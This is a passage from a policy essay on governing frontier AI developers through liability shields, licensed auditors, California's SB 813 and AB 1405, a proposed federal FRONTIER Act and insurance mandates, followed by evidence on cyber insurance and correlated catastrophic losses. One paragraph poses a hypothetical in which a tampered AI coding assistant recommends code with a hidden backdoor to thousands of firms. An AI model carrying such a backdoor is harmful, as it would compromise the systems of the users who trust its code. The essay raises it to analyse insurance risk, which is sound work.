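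The shield could also discourage developers from doing more than the private body's standard requires, much as in Ohio. For example, a developer that feared lawsuits would add a safeguard that cost $10 million a year and prevented $30 million a year in damages from misuse. A certified developer whose oversight body didn't require the safeguard would save no money by adding it, though it might protect its reputation. Its insurer would have no misuse claims to price, so premiums wouldn't give the developer a reason to add the safeguard either.

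The telephone comparison is weaker than Ball suggests, because an AI developer has far more control over misuse than a phone company does. The developer trains its model to refuse some requests and decides who gets the version with fewer safeguards, whereas a phone company can't build a line that detects fraud and ends the call. Ball also mentions that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the US, so the firms in his own examples gave up much more freedom than an opt-in certificate would require.

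Ball's scheme also depends on the threat of liability, even though he considers liability a poor way to govern frontier AI. The shield is worth having only if developers have reason to fear lawsuits over misuse. Where the law makes such claims hard to win, a careless developer would have little reason to pay for an annual audit, and most of the firms that joined would be ones that wanted an audit anyway.

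Ball also offers softer versions. The protection could stop at a set level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Or certification could create only a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could overturn with evidence. This would address much of the complaint about victims, though he expects fewer developers would then join.

### What California enacted

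California came close to trying the softer version in a state bill, SB 813. An early draft would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill came from Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was then a fellow, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). A later draft replaced the attorney general with a new commission that would have published minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

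The bill no longer included the presumption or the commission when Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, which must cover conflicts of interest, false statements, poor documentation and lapses in the auditor's own cybersecurity.

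An auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out the most direct form of bribery, though a company can still hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the result.

The law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. If somebody sues a developer, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it gives the developer useful evidence but doesn't make it immune from liability. These terms remove most of the objections to Ball's trade, but also most of a developer's reason to take part.

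A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit in California must first register with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines covered audits as those that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must avoid financial ties that could impair their judgment and may not punish whistleblowers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

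AB 1405 became weaker in the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for OpenAI after auditing it would therefore have a reason to be lenient.

Both bills are law, but neither scheme is in operation yet. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency expected the 2025 version of that bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is small next to the budgets of the companies involved, but the agency will need technical staff who could earn much more elsewhere.

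### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, describes its standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Each developer would write its own plan for managing severe risks. According to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who also favours the bill, a licensed verifier would then judge whether the plan would be good enough if the developer followed it properly.

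According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large frontier developers would have to undergo an assessment at least every six months and give the verifier prompt access to unredacted material. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the findings, the verifier would have another seven days to give its opinion, and the responsible Under Secretary would receive a report within 30 days. The summary doesn't specify who would pay, but it would presumably be the developer.

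Assessment every six months is frequent for auditing, but perhaps not for frontier AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in September 2026, and AISI had tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December. Unless a release triggered an extra assessment, a model could be launched and replaced between two scheduled ones.

If a verifier found a serious gap, the government would still have limited power to act. The bill would let the Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). This would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps earlier. That seems right, since a plan can be clearly inadequate for months before any danger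 is imminent.

The bill would also stop states from imposing some new duties on developers in this area, which is a drawback if the federal scheme turns out to be weak.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It has sponsors from both parties, so it could still pass after the change of control.

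### Making developers insure

Trout thinks that other market-based proposals, including those of Hadfield and Clark and of Ball, are "trying to reinvent the wheel", because insurers already exist, inspect their customers, and answer to supervisors who know how to regulate them. He would instead require frontier developers to buy a specific kind of insurance.

He would prefer an insurance mandate that covers only a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies tend to exclude, and that limits their choice of insurer. He thinks this would be better than covering many AI companies for modest losses and letting them choose almost any insurer.

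The amount of cover matters for safety because it limits how much an insurer can spend on inspections. If an AI company buys $1 million of cover at a premium of 1%, the insurer collects $10,000 a year, which would barely pay for an expert to read the company's documents. A developer with $2 billion of cover at the same rate would pay $20 million a year. The insurer could spend a quarter of that on inspections and still have a strong interest in the results.

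Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. He would not allow a pure captive, which is an insurer owned by the only company it covers. The developer would be paying premiums to itself, and the captive's inspectors would work for the company they inspected.

Under this design, the legislature requires developers to insure, and the insurer writes and checks the safety conditions. Developers pay for the checking through their premiums. An insurance supervisor can intervene if the insurer is badly run. Unlike the licensed verifiers, an insurer that misses a danger would lose its own money, up to the policy limit.

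Skeptics usually doubt that anyone can price such a risk. Trout points to insurers' record with other catastrophes, including nuclear accidents, and expects prices to improve as insurers learn more. His argument is reassuring for risks that produce some evidence every year, but an insurer of AI catastrophes might go a decade without a claim and still not know whether its price was right.

Another worry is that a mandate would create a powerful insurance lobby. Trout counts insurers' campaigns for stricter rules among the ways they reduce harm, but a monopoly insurer would also want to keep its monopoly and might campaign for lower caps on developers' liability.

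An insurance mandate could also displace regulation if legislators decided that insurance had dealt with the problem. But the two can coexist, as they have in the US nuclear industry. Trout doesn't address whether insurance works better than licensing or direct supervision.

The mandate would also leave a gap, because Trout's case for it is about accidents rather than deliberate attacks. If a country also adopted Ball's shield, developers might be insured against their own accidents while nobody paid for the harm criminals did with their models.

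### Where voluntary coordination stops

All these designs rely on private expertise, and nearly all use the law to do something a coalition can't. CrowdStrike can invite a developer to join QuiltWorks, but it can't force the developer to open its model to a tester, ban an incompetent auditor from the market, or promise members protection from other people's lawsuits. Even Ball's proposal, which would make participation optional, needs a statute to create the reward for joining and courts to make staying out less attractive.

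SB 813 comes closest to being an exception, because developers can ignore it without legal penalty. But the state still decides who may use the official title of verifier, which gives customers and insurers a better guide than an auditor's own advertising.

### Whether the overseers would compete by being lenient

| Design | Must developers take part? | Who pays the overseer? | What could a lenient overseer lose? |
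|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Yes | The developer | Its licence |
| Ball's certification | No | Probably the developer | Its licence, and with it every client's legal protection |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The audited company | Its designation or registration |
| FRONTIER Act | Only the very large ones | Probably the developer | Its licence |
| Trout's mandate | Major frontier developers | The developer, through premiums | Its own money |

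*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study the incentives in Hadfield and Clark's proposal. In the model, each private regulator decides whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe work. Developers see that choice and then decide how careful to be. Good methods are expensive, so regulators don't invest in them without an incentive from the government.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch does not keep them checking thoroughly. Suppose thorough checking costs a regulator an extra $1 million a year for each developer. If developers know that the regulator is thorough, they operate safely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. It then ends up $1 million per developer worse off than a regulator that skips the thorough checks, so eventually no regulator does them.

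Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught. If the payment is $2 million, a thorough regulator keeps $1 million after costs. A lazy one keeps the full $2 million unless the government discovers its failure, in which case it gets nothing. With these numbers, a regulator earns more by being thorough only if the government discovers more than half of such failures.

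The model matches developers with regulators, so it tests whether regulators get lazy better than it tests whether developers shop around for the laziest one. It also assumes that the government pays, but none of the current laws and proposals clearly provides for this, and they rely mostly on the threat of losing a licence.

That threat looks weakest in the FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk lists two grounds for revoking a licence, material misrepresentation and loss of independence, and says verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits over harms they assess. Fathom describes a wider power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". On PolicyRisk's narrower reading, an honest and independent verifier could keep its licence even if it was far too easily satisfied.

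Trout's single insurer would have no competitors, so developers could not shop around. But it would be a mutual, owned by the same few developers it inspects, and they might all prefer lenient conditions. However, each would have to help pay for a disaster at any of the others, so OpenAI would have a financial reason to want strict inspections at Anthropic, and vice versa.

Stopping developers from choosing their own overseer would be simpler. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and re-tested a sample of their readings. The reports became more truthful, and these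 factories cut their pollution.

Repeating an assessment of a frontier model is much harder than re-testing a chimney, but a government could still assign licensed verifiers to developers, collect the fees itself, and have a body such as AISI repeat some of the tests. Developers could no longer choose a cheaper or quicker verifier, and that freedom is part of what Hadfield, Clark and Ball want from a market. Verifiers could still compete over methods if the government gave more work to those whose results the repeat tests confirmed.

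## Whether cyber insurers make their customers more secure

Trout's mandate, and most of the case for industry coordination, depends on insurers getting their customers to take more care. Insurers have sold cyber policies since the late 1990s, so there is a record to check. There is good evidence that insurers get firms to buy security products, and fair evidence that some of those products reduce attacks. But no study has clearly shown that having insurance reduces the number of attacks a firm suffers.

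### How an insurer judges a customer

Cyber insurers assess a customer's security, prescribe controls and help after an attack, according to Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* Suppose the hospital group from the QuiltWorks example applies for a policy. It first fills in a questionnaire on topics such as how quickly it installs patches and whether staff need multi-factor authentication to log in from home. The insurer can cheaply gather information about the inside of the network this way, but the accuracy of the answers depends on what the applicant knows. A manager might honestly answer that all remote access needs multi-factor authentication, unaware that a contractor still reaches one old server with just a password.

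The insurer or a specialist vendor may also scan the group's systems from the internet. The scan can find open connections, unpatched software and signs of infection, which the vendor turns into a security score. The scan might find the contractor's server if the vendor knows the server belongs to the group. It can't show whether the backups work or whether anyone reads the alerts. Insurers can repeat scans during the policy and warn customers about new flaws. In March 2024 they told policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and how to patch it, according to Pain and Romanosky.

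Insurers make some controls a condition of cover. TechTarget's *What CIOs need to know about cyber risk insurance issues* lists the usual ones in early 2026, including multi-factor authentication, backups that nobody can alter, a regular patching schedule, and endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches each machine for signs of attack. Insurers increasingly want proof, such as screenshots, logs or test results. A screenshot shows only that a setting was on when it was taken. If the hospital group later exempts its senior doctors from that setting, the insurer may not find out until there is a claim. A few insurers now ask for continuous data, which would reveal the change.

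Insurers sometimes turn customers away. Allianz refused to cover an airport that had weak backups, little control over its suppliers and no multi-factor authentication for remote access.

After an attack, the customer normally has to use lawyers and investigators from the insurer's approved panel. Using anyone else is a common cause of disputes over claims, according to Security Magazine. The investigators learn how the attacker got in, so they know best which controls failed. But Pain and Romanosky report that insurers often choose panel firms based on cost rather than competence.

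About 52% of insurers' claims spending goes to investigators, lawyers and other crisis services after an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) concludes that most policies encourage customers to manage the consequences of a breach rather than prevent one. Similarly, in a theoretical model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, the insured firm in most cases puts less effort into prevention and more into limiting the damage afterwards.

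### What happens to a firm's risk after it buys cover

Comparing attack rates at insured and uninsured firms can mislead because the two groups differ before any of them buy cover. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen studied US clients of a large broker between 2019 and 2022. Firms with past incidents or poor external security scores were more likely to buy cover, according to Ning's summary in Pain and Romanosky's report. A simple comparison of these firms would therefore make insurance look less effective than it is. The bias would run the other way if careful firms were more likely to buy.

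Ning also used the broker's surveys from 2021 and 2022 to separate firms that wanted cover from those that got it. A firm's own answers about its security helped predict whether it got cover, but its outside score did not. Outside scores also barely affected premiums. Insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping the amount of cover. Ning suggests that many insurers may not have had access to the scores.

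These premiums sound close to the flat premium in the earlier example, which gave an insured firm no financial reason to buy the $60,000 control. Yet Ning found no evidence, in either scores or incidents, that firms became riskier after buying insurance. Perhaps insurers' conditions made up for the weak price incentive, or firms had other reasons to avoid an attack, such as losses their policies didn't cover. The result is a fair answer to worries about moral hazard, but the case for regulation by insurance depends on firms becoming safer, and Ning's summary reports no such improvement.

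*MythBusters*, a before-and-after comparison by the broker Marsh and the University of St. Gallen, has a similar gap. Marsh is a QuiltWorks member and earns money from selling cyber policies. The study uses more than a decade of records on Marsh clients with revenue under $1 billion. Marsh and the university matched clients that bought cyber insurance with clients that never did but had similar ransomware trends beforehand. They then compared the two groups after the purchase, adjusting for revenue, number of employees, industry and location. They found no evidence that buying insurance increased the risk of a ransomware attack.

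Marsh presents this as good news for buyers who fear that insurance attracts criminals. But if insurers' conditions were preventing many ransomware attacks, the same comparison should have shown a large fall in attacks on buyers relative to other firms, and Marsh doesn't report one.

Insurance could still have a smaller benefit. Ransomware hits few firms in any one year, and Marsh doesn't give the number of firms, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Insured firms also have more reason to tell their broker about an attack, so Marsh's records may miss attacks on uninsured clients, which would make insurance look less protective than it is. Ning's study also came from St. Gallen and a large broker, so the two studies may share some data and shouldn't count as fully independent.

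### Whether the controls themselves work

Insurers could still improve security if they get firms to adopt controls that work. Surveys suggest that insurers do increase adoption. Pain and Romanosky cite one by the security vendor Delinea, in which 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, by the security vendor Sophos, 76% had invested more in security to apply for cover. Both vendors would like insurance to drive sales, but the figures are high enough that some effect on purchases seems very likely.

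But a product bought only to satisfy an application form may protect nobody, like the payroll company's unconfigured software. The law professor Shauhin Talesh calls insurers "symbolic regulators" in the subtitle of his book *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* compared firms that had disclosed ransomware attacks with similar firms that had not. It found little difference in the breadth of the two groups' security, which suggests that an insurer can't learn much by counting products.

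Specific controls look more promising. Another Marsh study found that each 25% increase in the use of EDR across a firm's computers was associated with a 10% lower probability of a breach, according to Insurance Business' *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*. If that means 25 percentage points, and the pattern holds at every level of use, a firm with EDR on all its computers would be about a third less likely to have a breach than a firm with none. Firms with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication were 9% less likely to have a cyber event than firms with weaker forms.

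These are correlations from a broker's own clients. A firm that puts EDR on every machine probably also has a larger security team, which may deserve some of the credit. The 9% figure compares better authentication with worse, so it doesn't measure the benefit of moving away from password-only authentication.

Reconstructing real attacks avoids some of this problem because it looks at what would have blocked the attacker. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) did this for nine ransomware cases, using the basic controls in a UK government-backed certification scheme. In theory, those controls alone could have blocked every route into the victim in six cases. The sample is small, though, and the exercise assumes that the victim would have applied the controls properly.

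Insurers' own claims figures are weaker evidence. Coalition, one of the QuiltWorks insurers, reported that its claims frequency fell 7% in 2024 to 1.48%, or about 15 claims per 1,000 policies. Its head of claims said the drop "clearly demonstrates" that its mix of insurance and monitoring works, according to Risk & Insurance's *Active Cyber Risk Management Drives 7% Decrease in Claims Frequency*. But Coalition was already selling this approach in 2023, when claims frequency rose 13%. If both figures cover the same kinds of customer, the 2024 rate was still about 5% higher than in 2022.

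### The ransomware years

Ransomware claims surged in 2020 and 2021. Insurers responded by raising prices sharply, scanning more applicants and requiring more security controls. Losses later fell, so this period looks like a natural test of whether strict insurers make their customers safer.

The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Trout puts the normal target at 40% to 60% and reports that cyber insurers' ratios rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, then returned to their earlier levels. He also reports that among the insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% paid out more in claims than they collected in premiums between 2015 and 2017, and those insurers usually recovered within a year or two.

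That is a good record for pricing, but a loss ratio can recover without any customer becoming safer. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $70 million in claims, a loss ratio of 70%. If it raises premiums by half and its claims stay the same, the ratio falls to about 47%, even though its customers suffer as many attacks as before.

Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, when criminals exploited public fear and the sudden move to working from home. If he is right, the surge does not show that insurers had misjudged ordinary cyber risk. It is also less clear that their new conditions solved the problem, because firms had time to secure their remote systems and might have done so anyway. Nearly all insurers tightened their conditions at about the same time, so there is no obvious group of unaffected firms for comparison.

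*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to get around this by comparing insurers with one another. In 2019, among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the five with the highest loss ratios averaged 53 percentage points more than the five with the lowest. In 2020 the gap was 74 points. The paper argues that pricing alone can't explain gaps this large, so choosing customers carefully, requiring security controls and giving advice must also have had an effect.

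The difference may be real, but the wider gap is weak evidence for it. If claims rise by half at two insurers with loss ratios of 20% and 70%, the ratios become 30% and 105%, and the gap grows from 50 points to 75 even though neither insurer has become better or worse at preventing losses. Each quartile also contains only five groups, so a few large claims could move an insurer from the best quartile to the worst. An insurer that avoids risky customers will also have a low loss ratio without making anyone safer, because those customers can buy cover elsewhere or go without it.

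Insurers had little data when they changed their rules. An underwriter whose company overhauled its approach to ransomware after losses in 2020 told Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods that the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data", according to slides shown at a meeting of the US insurance commissioners' association (NAIC, 2024). Experienced people can make good guesses, and requiring multi-factor authentication was probably one. But an insurer that relies on guesses will struggle to notice when a required control stops working.

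### Whether conditions loosened as prices fell

Cyber insurance prices have been falling since the third quarter of 2023, according to Marsh's index, which S&P Global cites. By 2026 they were roughly 30% below their mid-2022 peak, Global Finance reports. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* puts the worldwide fall at about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Marsh's quarterly readings for 2025 show smaller falls, of 6% to 7%, perhaps because the two companies have different customers. US prices have started to stabilise as insurers worry about profits. A Marsh broker described the UK market in mid-2026 as "a bit of a bloodbath", with prices down 7% on average and 19% for companies with revenue of £1 billion to £5 billion.

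Insurers don't seem to have dropped the main security controls they require. TechTarget reported in January 2026 that insurers wanted more proof of security than before and insisted on multi-factor authentication for important accounts, even though cover was cheap and plentiful. Most of the people it quotes work for security vendors or advisers, who gain when customers believe insurers are strict. S&P Global mentions wider coverage along with lower prices, but an insurer can widen cover without relaxing its security requirements.

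No public dataset tracks the controls that insurers required each year or the exceptions they made, and loosening would probably start with exceptions. For example, an insurer eager to keep a large customer might accept a promise to install EDR by next summer. The evidence suggests that insurers kept their formal requirements during the price war, though nobody outside the industry knows how strictly they apply them.

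Lower prices weaken the financial incentive to buy security controls in any case. The firm in the earlier example paid a flat premium of $200,000, so a 30% fall would save it $60,000 a year whether or not it bought the control, which also costs $60,000. If the discount for the control shrank in proportion, from $100,000 to $70,000, buying the control would still save the firm money, but only $10,000 instead of $40,000.

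Even strict insurers can set security requirements only for firms that buy cover. Swiss Re estimates that 60% to 70% of large companies have cyber insurance, compared with 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized firms and 5% to 10% of the very smallest. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, cites an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents.

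### Why insurers learn so little from breaches

An insurer should be able to learn which controls prevent losses by comparing customers' applications with their later claims. A RAND researcher recommends this comparison in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers*. But a claims file often records what the breach cost and not how it happened.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods trace part of the problem to lawyers in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). When a US company discovers a breach, it usually calls a hotline run by a law firm. The lawyers bring in the investigators so that the company can argue that the investigation is part of their legal advice and therefore privileged, meaning that opponents in a lawsuit cannot demand to see it. A written finding that the company ignored a flaw for six months, for example, would be very useful to people suing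 over their stolen data. Lawyers therefore often discourage investigators from writing a report or putting recommendations on paper, and they restrict access to anything the investigators do write.

Each lawyer's advice may be sensible for the client, but the result is bad for security. The hospital group's technicians might never get a clear list of what to fix. Its insurer could pay for the investigation and still not learn which control failed, and other hospitals would learn nothing. Pain and Romanosky add that a contractor running the victim's IT may say little, for fear of admitting that its own mistake let the attacker in.

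The claims feedback that CrowdStrike promises in QuiltWorks could get around part of this problem. Falcon records activity on a customer's machines before and during an attack, so an insurer might learn from it that a server lacked a patch even if no investigator wrote that down.

Lawyers may object to this too. A record that the hospital group knew about a flaw and left it open would help an opponent in court, and sharing it with an insurer, a vendor and a consultancy could make it harder to keep private. The group's lawyers might tell it to stop sharing data as soon as a breach is suspected, when the data would be most useful. Falcon's records also leave out organisations that don't use it. CrowdStrike has not explained how it would handle any of these problems. A law that protected factual findings from use in lawsuits would help, as would the mandatory reporting Schwarcz and Wolff propose,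 but a coalition can't create either by contract.

### Underwriting for AI-enabled attacks

Insurers have started to ask about AI, but they have changed their methods less than their publicity might suggest. TechTarget reports that underwriters now ask customers detailed questions about how they use and control AI systems. Some insurers also use language models to turn internet scans into underwriting data, according to Help Net Security's *What insurers expect from cyber risk in 2026*, which summarises a study by the risk-modelling company CyberCube. CyberCube found that wider changes to pricing and customer selection remained gradual.

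Insurers have so far had little reason to hurry based on AI-related claims, which Swiss Re describes as limited. In June the broker Willis said that AI was making existing threats worse but was not yet causing claims on its own, according to Insurance Business' *Willis finds cyber coverage adequate for most breaches and first-party losses*.

Woods (2026), who now works for the insurer Coalition, reports in *Viewpoint* that the overall frequency of claims stayed fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. The main exception was business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into someone's inbox. Claims for it rose 30% in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods thinks AI contributed, because attackers can use it to write the messages, steal passwords and search the inbox for something valuable. He also describes a customer who sent $190,000 to criminals after a video call with a deepfake of a chief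 executive.

EvilTokens, one of the new tools, uses device-code phishing, which tricks people into approving the attacker's login. The victim completes the multi-factor check on the attacker's behalf, so multi-factor authentication, the control insurers are proudest of, may not stop it. An insurer that asks only whether a customer has multi-factor authentication would miss the danger. It would also have to ask whether the customer has blocked device-code logins.

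Claims up to mid-2026 also provide little evidence about the newest models. ARTEX appeared in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and insurers often need months to learn what an attack cost. The lack of AI-related claims is evidence about 2025, but it would be a mistake to base the conditions for 2027 on it.

### A study that could settle the question

The cleanest test would be for an insurer to phase in a new required control at random, so that some customers must adopt it at this year's renewal and others have until the next one. Researchers would then count attacks in both groups. Insurers often phase in requirements anyway, so this need not leave anyone worse protected than usual. If no insurer agreed to randomize, researchers could compare customers who happened to renew just before the requirement began with those who renewed just after.

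The researchers would have to keep following firms that left for a laxer insurer, because otherwise the insurer could look successful merely by losing its least secure customers. They should also count attacks that never led to a claim and losses suffered by outsiders, such as patients whose records were stolen.

The main obstacle is the number of firms a study would need. If 1.48% of firms have a claim each year, as at Coalition, a one-year study would need about 23,500 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth cut in claims at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 9% cut, like the one that Marsh associates with better authentication, it would need more than 120,000 in each. Few insurers have that many cyber customers, so most would have to pool their data with others or wait several years for an answer.

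This experiment would show whether imposing a control works, but not whether buying insurance does. To test insurance itself, Marsh could repeat its comparison, publish the sample size, check attacks on uninsured clients against an independent source, and separate the results by how strict each insurer was. If customers of strict insurers had fewer attacks after buying cover and customers of lax insurers did not, that would be the best evidence yet that insurers can do part of a regulator's job.

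## Whether private insurance can carry a loss that hits thousands of firms at once

Private insurers can comfortably pay ordinary cyber claims, but accumulated losses from a single event are much harder for them to cover. An insurer could make all its customers a little safer and still go bankrupt if one flaw hit thousands of them in the same week. So far, insurers have dealt with this risk mainly by limiting what they promise to pay.

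### How one shared flaw changes the arithmetic

Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 cyber policies. Each customer has a 2% chance each year of an attack that leads to a $1 million claim, and an attack on one customer doesn't make an attack on another more likely. The insurer expects 200 claims a year, or $200 million. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14 claims, or $14 million. In about 19 years out of 20, claims will total between $172 million and $228 million.

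Now suppose that half the customers use the same software. Each customer has a 1.5% chance of an independent attack, which costs the insurer $150 million a year on average. There is also a 1% chance each year that attackers exploit a flaw in the shared software and all 5,000 of its users claim $1 million each. That adds 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, so the average is still $200 million. But the standard deviation is now about $500 million, and a year when attackers exploit the flaw costs more than $5 billion, over 25 times the average.

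Like the lax insurer in the earlier example, this insurer probably won't see the danger in its own records, because it has a 90% chance of going ten years without the big loss.

The shared flaw also makes the insurance much more expensive, because an insurer has to hold enough capital to survive a bad year. EU rules, for example, require enough to pay claims in all but the worst year in 200, and investors might want a return of 8% a year on that capital.

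| | Independent attacks only | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $200 million | $200 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | about $240 million | about $5.15 billion |
| Capital needed beyond average claims | about $40 million | about $4.95 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital, per policy | about $320 | about $39,600 |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | about $20,300 | about $59,600 |

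Few customers would pay almost $60,000 for a policy that returns $20,000 on average. An insurer could charge less by holding less capital, but then it might not be able to pay when the flaw appeared. If the chance of the shared flaw were 0.4% a year instead of 1%, the event would be rarer than once in 200 years, and the insurer could ignore it and still meet the capital requirement.

Selling more policies doesn't protect an insurer from a loss that hits many customers at once. If attacks are independent, doubling the number of customers raises the standard deviation of total losses by only about 41%. But if half of the new customers also use the shared software, the worst loss doubles. Reinsurance spreads the loss over more companies, but covering insurers in ten countries gives a reinsurer little protection if firms in all ten run the same software.

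### Limiting the loss by contract

The 1% chance in the example is invented, and a real insurer has no good way to estimate it. Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* describes a similar case, in which an insurer has 10,000 policies that each pay up to $2 million, and collects $150 million a year in premiums. Ordinary incidents cost it about $50 million a year, a figure it can check against its own records. But suppose 4,000 customers use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody tampers with the underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. Nothing like this has happened on a large scale, so nobody can put a reliable probability on it. The insurer can calculate only the most it could owe, which is $8 billion, or 53 years of premiums.

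Gen Re, a reinsurer, recommends changing the contract. The insurer could add a sub-limit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss, of $100,000 per policy for attacks that come through a shared software supplier. It would then owe at most $400 million for an attack through the coding assistant, or about 267% of a year's premiums. Reinsurers that share an insurer's cyber losses often cap their liability at around 300% of the premiums they receive, so an event of this size would probably stay within the cap.

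Setting a lower limit for widespread events is sound advice for the insurer, but it doesn't make the loss any smaller. If all 4,000 customers suffered $2 million of damage each and could claim only $100,000, they would have to bear $7.6 billion themselves. A hospital group with a $2 million policy might think it was well insured and discover only after the attack that the lower limit applied. That limit may also apply more often than customers expect, because the industry's model wording counts an event as widespread once it affects five outside computer systems, though insurers can change that number.

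The insurer also has to know which customers depend on which supplier. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, notes that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. Without that information, an insurer can't distinguish a company that drafts emails with the model from one that would have to close if the model failed.

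### NotPetya and the dispute over Merck's claim

The closest real example is NotPetya. In June 2017 attackers hid malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, while insured losses were about $3 billion. The US and UK governments blamed the Russian military.

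Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, which covered damage to computers and data. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in January 2022, finding that the exclusion applied to traditional armed conflict and that the insurers could have updated it to include cyber attacks but hadn't. An appeals court agreed in 2023. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the loss and shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

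Merck's claim also weakens one of Trout's arguments. He took the low claims at US cyber insurers in 2017 as a sign that the industry prices cyber risk well overall. But Merck's claim, equal to nearly half the total insured loss, was against property insurers. Cyber insurers could therefore have low claims in a year when other insurers faced a very large cyber loss.

Merck's policies are an example of silent cover, meaning they neither clearly included nor clearly excluded this kind of loss. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, responded by requiring property policies to state whether they cover cyber losses. It later required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks. Both kinds of policy might now exclude a company's losses from another NotPetya.

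A clear exclusion for state-backed attacks can still lead to a dispute if nobody can agree on who carried out the attack. Lloyd's requires policies to set out a robust way of attributing an attack to a state, but an investigation could take months. Tools like ARTEX may make attribution harder, since spies and ordinary criminals can download the same program and leave similar traces.

### The CrowdStrike outage

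On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its Falcon customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to pay only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube estimated that insurers worldwide would lose $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both companies' figures are estimates made soon after the outage, not totals of claims paid.

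Insurers got through the CrowdStrike outage easily, partly because their customers bore most of the cost. Cyber policies usually pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours, and some give less cover for accidental failures than for attacks. Large companies also tend to insure themselves for much less than they could lose. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which argued that its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million.

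The outage was a mild test in other ways. Nobody was trying to prolong it, no data was stolen, and a fix was available almost at once. An attacker who got control of the same update system could have encrypted the machines.

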